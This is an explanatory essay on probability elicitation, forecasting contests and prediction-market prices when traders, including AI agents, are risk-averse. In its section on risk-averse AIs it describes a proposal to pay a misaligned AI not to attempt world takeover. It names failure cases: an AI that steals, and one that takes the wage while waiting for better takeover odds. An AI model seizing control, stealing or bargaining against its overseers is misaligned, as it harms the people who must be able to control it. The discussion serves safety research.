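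The two-step method can correct misreports without identifying their cause, because the effects of both misunderstood payments and risk aversion show up in the first step. But the correction works only if people misreport in the same way about urns and recessions, and Hossain and Okui doubt that they always do. The method also requires many extra questions, and it would still give the wrong correction for someone who has a stake in the recession but none in the urn.

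No correction can separate beliefs that produce the same report. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2016) notes that people with moderate beliefs often report exactly one half, and shows that loss aversion can explain this. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q, treats the safe payment for reporting one half as normal, and feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. Moving the report slightly above one half raises the payment if the event happens and lowers it by about the same amount if it doesn't, so the move is worthwhile only if q > 2(1 − q), or q > 2/3. By symmetry, moving below one half is worthwhile only if q < 1/3. Everyone with a belief between one third and two thirds therefore reports one half, and a researcher who sees that report can infer only that the belief is in that range.

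### Contests that reward only the top ranks

Many forecasting platforms rank people by a proper score and reward only the best. Forecasters on these platforms want a high chance of an exceptional score, even if their average score is worse as a result. They therefore have an incentive to take risks, whatever their attitude to money.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it has a probability of 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting anything above 0.9, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

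Larger contests produce the same incentive. Suppose 100 people forecast ten evenly matched games and all report 0.5 for each, so they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them instead picks a side in each game and reports 0.6 for it, that person has a 38% chance of guessing at least six games correctly and beating everyone else. The change raises that person's average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.26. If the other 99 then also pick sides at random and report 0.6, someone who reports 0.9 has about a 5% chance of winning, five times an equal share.

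Some contestants choose their forecasts to maximise their chance of a prize, as some Probability Football players seem to have done. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, who modelled both the basketball games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of contestants' strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. An average of honest forecasts tends to be too close to one half, and exaggeration can offset this. Witkowski and colleagues still prefer to collect honest forecasts and combine them with a better method than a simple average.

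### A truthful contest

A contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, cannot always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by noting that such a contest has finitely many possible results but forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must do equally well.

Their solution is a lottery with odds that depend on accuracy. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

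1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average R of the others),

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − error². These probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so the only way to improve their chance is to maximise their own expected score, and that requires honesty. Since there is a single prize, risk aversion does not matter, for the same reason as in Hossain and Okui's method.

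In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.9% chance with a report of 0.91.

The drawback is that skill has little influence on who wins. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 100 people even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, no truthful contest between two forecasters on one event can favour the better forecaster more strongly than this mechanism does.

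When there are many events, they propose running a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters regard the events as independent, so that news about one would not change their forecast for another. Contracts on the same party winning different states would not meet this condition.

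The number of events required can be very large. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and one forecaster reports 0.5 while the other reports 0.6. The better forecaster wins each lottery only 50.5% of the time, so it takes about 27,000 events to give them a 95% chance of the prize. Ranking the two by total score would take about 270 events, if both still reported what they believed.

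## AI agents with trained or assigned risk attitudes

A developer can partly choose an AI agent's attitude to risk by training the agent or describing an attitude in its instructions, whereas people enter a market with their attitudes already formed. The pricing models apply to any trader whose bets depend on a belief, a budget and a utility function, so they also predict how developers' choices would affect prices. Experiments with AI traders have so far tested only a few of these predictions.

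### Why developers might want risk-averse AIs

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should consider making their AIs risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. They worry that an AI could end up with goals its developer did not intend and try to seize control of the world. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of success would want more than half of everything in return for not trying. A risk-averse AI might settle for a small payment that it was fairly sure to receive.

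Their main example is a CARA agent with a = 0.01 per dollar, the same coefficient as the CARA trader in earlier examples. They write its utility as 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never reaches 1, so a 50% chance of unlimited wealth is worth at most 0.5. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and it sees a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers the promise if

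0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires x to be above 100 ln 51, or about $393. (Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394.) If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about ten cents a day is worth that much.

They recommend CARA partly because its utility has an upper limit. CRRA utility also has one when γ is above 1, but a CRRA agent, unlike a CARA agent, risks more dollars as it gets richer. A trainer can also tell which gamble a CARA agent should choose without knowing how rich the agent thinks it is.

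Making an AI more risk-averse does not always make it safer. With a = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10, but with a = 0.1, which makes it more risk-averse, it would steal. The scheme also fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it, and an AI that expected its chances of a successful takeover to improve could accept the wage while it waited.

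The report series *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives different reasons for shaping risk attitudes. An agent should take risks that its user would accept, and reckless agents could harm other people. Agents matched to their users would vary in their risk attitudes as much as the users do, whereas agents trained to meet Thornley and MacAskill's target would all have roughly the same utility function.

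### Money, scores and training reward

An AI can be risk-averse about one quantity and not about another.

- **Money.** This is the risk aversion of the pricing models, and it changes how much the agent bets.
- **A score.** The agent cares about points, such as a forecasting score, and prefers a sure score to an uncertain one. This changes the probabilities it reports, but it may treat money quite differently.
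- **Training reward.** The training algorithm gives extra weight to cases in which the model earns a low reward. This describes the algorithm, and the finished model could have any attitude to money.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method meant to reduce rare but harmful outputs by improving the average training reward over the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model and lets people adjust its caution about these worst cases when they run it. A model trained either way might write less harmful text and still accept every risky bet.

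Thornley and MacAskill considered paying AIs in points, which would cost almost nothing. They decided against it because an AI that was cautious about points might also want something money can buy, and might gamble freely to get it. For the same reason, an agent's cautious forecasts on a leaderboard are weak evidence of how it would trade with real money.

### Training on a score and paying by one

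Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast and rewards it with the quadratic score, 1 − error². Among questions that the model cannot tell apart, the event happens 80% of the time. Because the score is proper, the model's average reward on these questions is highest if it reports 0.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward, so it pushes the report towards 0.8. The model's attitude to money makes no difference, because the algorithm itself is risk-neutral about the score. (Training may stop before it reaches the best report.)

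An algorithm that concentrates on the worst cases would distort a forecaster's reports. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the algorithm maximises the average score over the worst half of cases. If the report is above 0.5, that half contains every case in which the event does not happen (20% of all cases) and some in which it does (30%). The event happens in 60% of this half, so the best report is 0.6. If the algorithm used only the worst fifth, the best report would be 0.5. Methods designed to prevent harmful outputs could therefore make a forecaster badly under-confident.

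Paying a risk-averse agent according to its score also distorts its reports, as it does with a cautious person. A developer who followed Thornley and MacAskill's advice and then paid the AI for good forecasts would have this problem.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest a solution, which they compare to the bonuses of hedge fund traders. The payment can curve upwards so that it cancels the agent's risk aversion. For a score s, choose the payment P so that

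1 − e^(−0.01P) = 0.5s, or P = −100 ln(1 − 0.5s).

The agent's utility is then proportional to its score, so it does best by reporting honestly. A perfect forecast earns $69.31. The table compares this rule with a payment proportional to the score, with the same maximum, for agents who believe the probability is 0.80.

| Agent | Report if payment is proportional to the score | Report under the curved payment |
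|---|---|---|
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.800 | 0.874 |

The curved payment makes a risk-neutral agent exaggerate, so the developer has to know how risk-averse the agent really is. Paying the agent in chances to win a fixed prize avoids that requirement.

Thornley and MacAskill also propose teaching risk aversion with curved payments. During ordinary training, the developer would pay the AI so that each unit of reward added the same amount to its utility under the target function. Suppose an AI with a = 0.01 starts with nothing and each success adds 0.1 to its utility. The first success earns $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. No finite payment could add another 0.1 for the tenth, so the developer has to limit the total reward.

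With these payments, the behaviour that earns the highest expected reward also gives a CARA agent the highest expected utility. The scheme cannot teach anything about risk if the total reward has only two possible values, because every agent then wants the best chance of the larger payment. Lottery payments for forecasts work for the same reason. A more basic doubt is whether training would make a model care about the money. The payments do not change the reward, so a model that ignored them and did its tasks well would receive just as much reward.

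### Training models to be cautious

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with low stakes. They wanted to know whether its caution would carry over to enormous stakes, since nobody can afford to train an AI on those. Their methods included:

- fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers that were correct for a CARA agent with a = 0.01;
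- a variant that replaced 300 of those questions with ones in which two or three options were equally good;
- direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, using 600 pairs in which the worse answer maximised expected money;
- steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations while it runs.

Thornley and MacAskill write that the learned caution generalised "substantially (though imperfectly)" to astronomically high stakes. Thornley is also one of the experiment's authors.

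In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to make a model risk-averse by describing a character instead of showing correct answers. Their description combined short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", with the CARA formula. They gave one copy of the model the description in its instructions and trained another copy to respond the same way without it. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as questions about personal finance or research budgets. They excluded menus of gambles with stated probabilities because the main test used that format.

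In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything;
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything.

The second option has an expected gain of $678,800, compared with $14,280 for the first. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 still chooses the first, because at these stakes its choice depends only on the chance of ruin.

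Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the standard test, character training was competitive with the methods of Zhang and colleagues, even though those methods train models on the test's format. When the format changed, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. On the Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better. The comparison also somewhat favours character training because it uses the best of twelve character descriptions.

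In one of the changed formats, the model could divide a budget freely, much as a trader does. Models trained with the older methods often put the whole budget on the gamble, as Manski's traders would. The largest Gemma model was instead too cautious, and turned down gambles that were just good enough for a CARA agent to accept.

In the Gemma models, caution about the model's own money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to a user's money, which a trading agent will often handle. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could make them reluctant to hold contracts that settle far in the future.

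These tests used hypothetical choices, and an agent that gives cautious answers may not trade cautiously. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events for an agent based on gpt-4.1-nano. The agent was instructed to be conservative and to put no more than 20% of its money in one position. It traded heavily and lost 2.8% of its starting money, while an agent that traded at random lost 0.1%. This was a very small model, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones.

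### A market of agents with assigned risk tolerance

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, the economist Caleb Maresca ran 400 markets, each with ten agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He instructed five agents to have a high tolerance for risk and five to have a medium tolerance. Each agent had $10,000 and saw 200 random draws from an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. The agents traded with each other for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash elsewhere.

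Half of the markets settled after four days and the other half after two years. Over those two years, a safe investment would return 8% and a risky one 20% on average. Within each group, half of the markets paid interest on positions at the safe rate.

| Time to settlement | Interest | Average error of final price | Average gap between final price and mean belief | Wealth held in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
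| Four days | No | 2.0 points | 1.6 points | 75% |
| Two years | No | 2.8 points | 2.3 points | 17% |
| Four days | Yes | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 74% |
| Two years | Yes | 2.1 points | 1.7 points | 62% |

The longer wait added only 0.7 points to the error, although a model of lost interest had predicted about six. Paying interest removed 83% of the 0.7-point increase. Agents assigned a higher risk tolerance bet a larger share of their wealth. In the four-day markets, high-tolerance agents put over 80% of their wealth into contracts, and medium-tolerance agents put in about 65%. In the two-year markets without interest, these shares stayed below 50% and 20%, respectively.

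Pilot runs also included agents with a low tolerance for risk. They rarely traded and kept most or all of their money for the outside investments, so Maresca left them out of the experiment. Such agents would also have little effect on the price in an open market, because agents influence the price only when they trade.

The experiment is a weak test of whether risk attitudes push prices away from beliefs, because the agents had too little to disagree about. Each had 200 draws, so their beliefs should differ by only about 1.5 points (one standard deviation). Under the earlier approximation for modest disagreement, an event with a 5% chance would be priced 0.2 points too high if all traders had γ = ½ and 0.1 points too low if they had γ = 2. Both errors are smaller than the gap between buying and selling prices, which was at least a point. Only traders who staked everything, as in Manski's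 model, would produce a noticeable error, with a price of about 7.3 cents. The results do not settle whether that happened, because the published gaps between prices and beliefs do not show which was higher.

### Whether AI agents learn from prices

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI traders can work out what other traders know. Three agents, each starting with £1,000, took turns trading with an LMSR market maker. Together they had enough information to know the outcome for certain. The first round of experiments covered 1,772 markets and used eight models from several companies.

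Small budgets cannot explain the results. The market maker's b was 100, so an agent with £1,000 could have raised the price from 50 pence to over 99.99 pence.

The agents did well when the reasoning was simple. In the two easier kinds of market, the median final price of the correct outcome was almost £1. The median was 73 pence in the hard markets and 50 pence, no better than a coin toss, in the very hard ones.

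In the very hard markets, each of the three traders had a yes-or-no signal that only the other two could see. The contract paid out if exactly two signals were Yes. All three were Yes, so it was worthless. Suppose the price starts at 50 pence.

1. The first trader sees two Yeses and does not know the third signal, so they leave the price at 50 pence. If they had seen two Noes, they would have cut it to zero.
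2. The second trader also sees two Yeses and leaves the price alone. If the third trader's signal had been No, the second trader could have combined that with the first trader's inaction and known the outcome for certain.
3. The third trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that their own signal is Yes. They already know that the other two are, so they should sell until the price is close to zero.

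In theory, the price should reach the right answer after each trader has had one turn. People also find such puzzles hard. Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. These models did better in the three easier kinds of market but not in the very hard one, where prices that had been close to the wrong answer were now near one half.

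Letting the agents post public comments did not make prices more accurate, and neither did telling them what had worked in earlier markets. A price in a market of AI agents may therefore be near one half because the agents failed to combine what they knew, rather than because they were cautious or short of money.

### Copies of one model

If many traders use the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran LMSR markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Each started with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions.

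A fixed rule set the size of each bet. If an agent had confidence c in its chosen answer and the price was p, it spent a fraction c − p of its wealth, up to a cap of 95%. A Kelly bettor who took the price as given would spend (c − p)/(1 − p), so the agents bet 1 − p times the Kelly amount. At a price of 50 cents, an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would spend $45, while a Kelly bettor would spend $90. At 90 cents, they would spend $5 and $50 respectively.

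The difference would matter on an exchange because a trader whose side is expensive bets a smaller fraction of the Kelly amount than one whose side is cheap, which pulls the price towards 50 cents. For the optimist who puts the probability at 0.9 and the sceptic who puts it at 0.5, the rule gives a price of 64.3 cents, compared with 70 cents under full Kelly betting. So a rule that resembles Kelly betting does not necessarily make the price equal the mean belief.

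The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

N/(1 + (N − 1) × correlation).

Ten copies of an agent are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies would be equivalent to about the same number. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

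Training on people's preferences seems to make agents' errors more alike. In Tulu 3, another open model, the correlation between errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after direct preference optimisation, and in a larger version it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Agents based on different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten agents as informative as 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

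These numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is. The questions test common misconceptions, which many models learn from the same texts. Errors also correlate whenever some questions are harder than others, even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

Mixing models may help less as the models improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more similar in pairs of more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, though, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

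Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents received an accurate estimate of the asset's value, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. When they also read commentary claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, adding more of them made the price less accurate. In that case, the average error with only AI agents was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the error may be partly due to the agents following instructions.

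### What the pricing formulas predict for AI traders

The formulas imply several effects that these experiments did not measure.

How risk-averse an AI is may matter more than whether it is risk-averse at all. Thornley and MacAskill would accept a wide range of coefficients of risk aversion (a), and they show that humans could still afford to pay an AI with a = 0.000001. Suppose two AI traders with $10,000 each have the beliefs of the optimist and the sceptic. If a = 0.01, the price is 75 cents, and at 70 cents the optimist would spend only about $95. If a = 0.000001, the optimist would spend the whole $10,000 at 70 cents, as would a trader with any belief above about 0.703. The price is then about 50 cents, as in Manski's model. An AI that is cautious enough not to gamble on taking over the world may therefore bet everything it has in a prediction market.

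A CARA agent with a = 0.01 bets the same amount however rich it is, so giving it a larger account does not increase its influence. Unlike under log utility, winnings therefore do not give the more accurate traders more influence, and past results do not affect the price unless the agents change their beliefs.

If beliefs are roughly symmetric, a shared γ biases all prices towards one half or all prices away from it, so averaging over many contracts does not remove the bias. But copies of one model tend to agree, which keeps the bias small.

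Cautious agents drop out when trading has costs or other uses for money are attractive, as in Maresca's pilot runs. In theory, a CARA agent with no other use for its money trades at least a little whenever its belief differs from the price, but the amount can be too small to place. At a price of 50 cents, an agent with a = 1 and a belief of 0.52 wants 0.08 of a contract.

Risk attitudes are also likely to correlate with beliefs, because each model gets both from its training. Suppose all the agents in a market have CARA utility. Half use a model that gives an event a probability of 0.7, and half use one that gives it 0.4. One model is three times as risk-averse as the other.

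| More risk-averse model | Price |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.555 |
| The one that believes 0.4 | 0.630 |
| The one that believes 0.7 | 0.477 |

In a market of many different people, bold optimists and bold pessimists may roughly cancel out. But a market with two AI models behaves like a market with two traders, however many copies of each model are trading.

Copies also influence the price more than their information justifies. If ten copies put the probability at 0.9, two independent agents put it at 0.5, and all have log utility and equal wealth, the price is 83.3 cents. If the ten copies together counted as 1.4 agents, it would be 66.5 cents.

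Finally, an AI that depends on its wage has a stake in whether its developer keeps paying. Suppose the AI in Thornley and MacAskill's example thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer will default and that it will lose the $394. By the state-price formula, it would pay up to 34 cents for its first contract that pays $1 if the developer defaults, so reading this price as the AI's belief would overstate the probability it assigns to default by a factor of 34.

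### Imposing log utility or asking for forecasts

An operator who runs all the agents could ask each one for a probability and have a program place the Kelly bet for it, instead of letting the agents choose their own bets. On an exchange, the price would then equal the wealth-weighted mean of the reported beliefs, and agents with better records would gain influence over it.

This works only if the reports are honest. Suppose an agent with a = 0.01 receives the profits of a $1,000 account and knows the rule. It believes the probability is 0.9 when the price is 70 cents. If it reported 0.9, the program would buy 952 contracts, but 135 would maximize the agent's own expected utility, so it reports 0.728. Imposing log utility does not remove the agent's own risk attitude if its pay depends on the trades, so the operator would have to pay it in some other way or not pay it.

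If the reports are honest, the operator may not need a market. The Kelly price is a weighted average, so the operator can calculate it directly and update the weights by the same formula without any payments. The operator can also easily correct for copies by giving each model, rather than each agent, an equal starting weight. With ten models, the total log loss is then at most 2.3 worse than the best model's, if each model makes one forecast per question. The operator can also train the models on a proper score, which does not depend on their attitudes to money.

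An average of forecasts is too close to one half when each agent holds different evidence, and so is the price in a Kelly market. An operator who controls the agents can avoid this by showing each of them all the evidence. In Galanis's hardest markets, a model that saw all three signals would only have had to count them.

A market is more useful when agents can learn from its price, when they choose which questions to investigate, or when the operator cannot trust them all. Begin and colleagues compared their markets with debates, in which the agents read each other's arguments before answering. When nine agents were honest and one had instructions to act against the truth, debates gave the right answer 74% of the time and markets 68%. With one honest agent and nine dishonest ones, debates were right 44% of the time and markets 60%.

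Collecting forecasts directly therefore seems better for an operator with a trusted set of agents, although none of these studies compared it with a Kelly market. The operator of an open exchange controls neither the agents' bets nor their training. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges consider having traders disclose which model they use. Disclosure would help show how many independent opinions a price reflects, but correcting the price for risk aversion would also require knowing the agents' budgets and risk settings.
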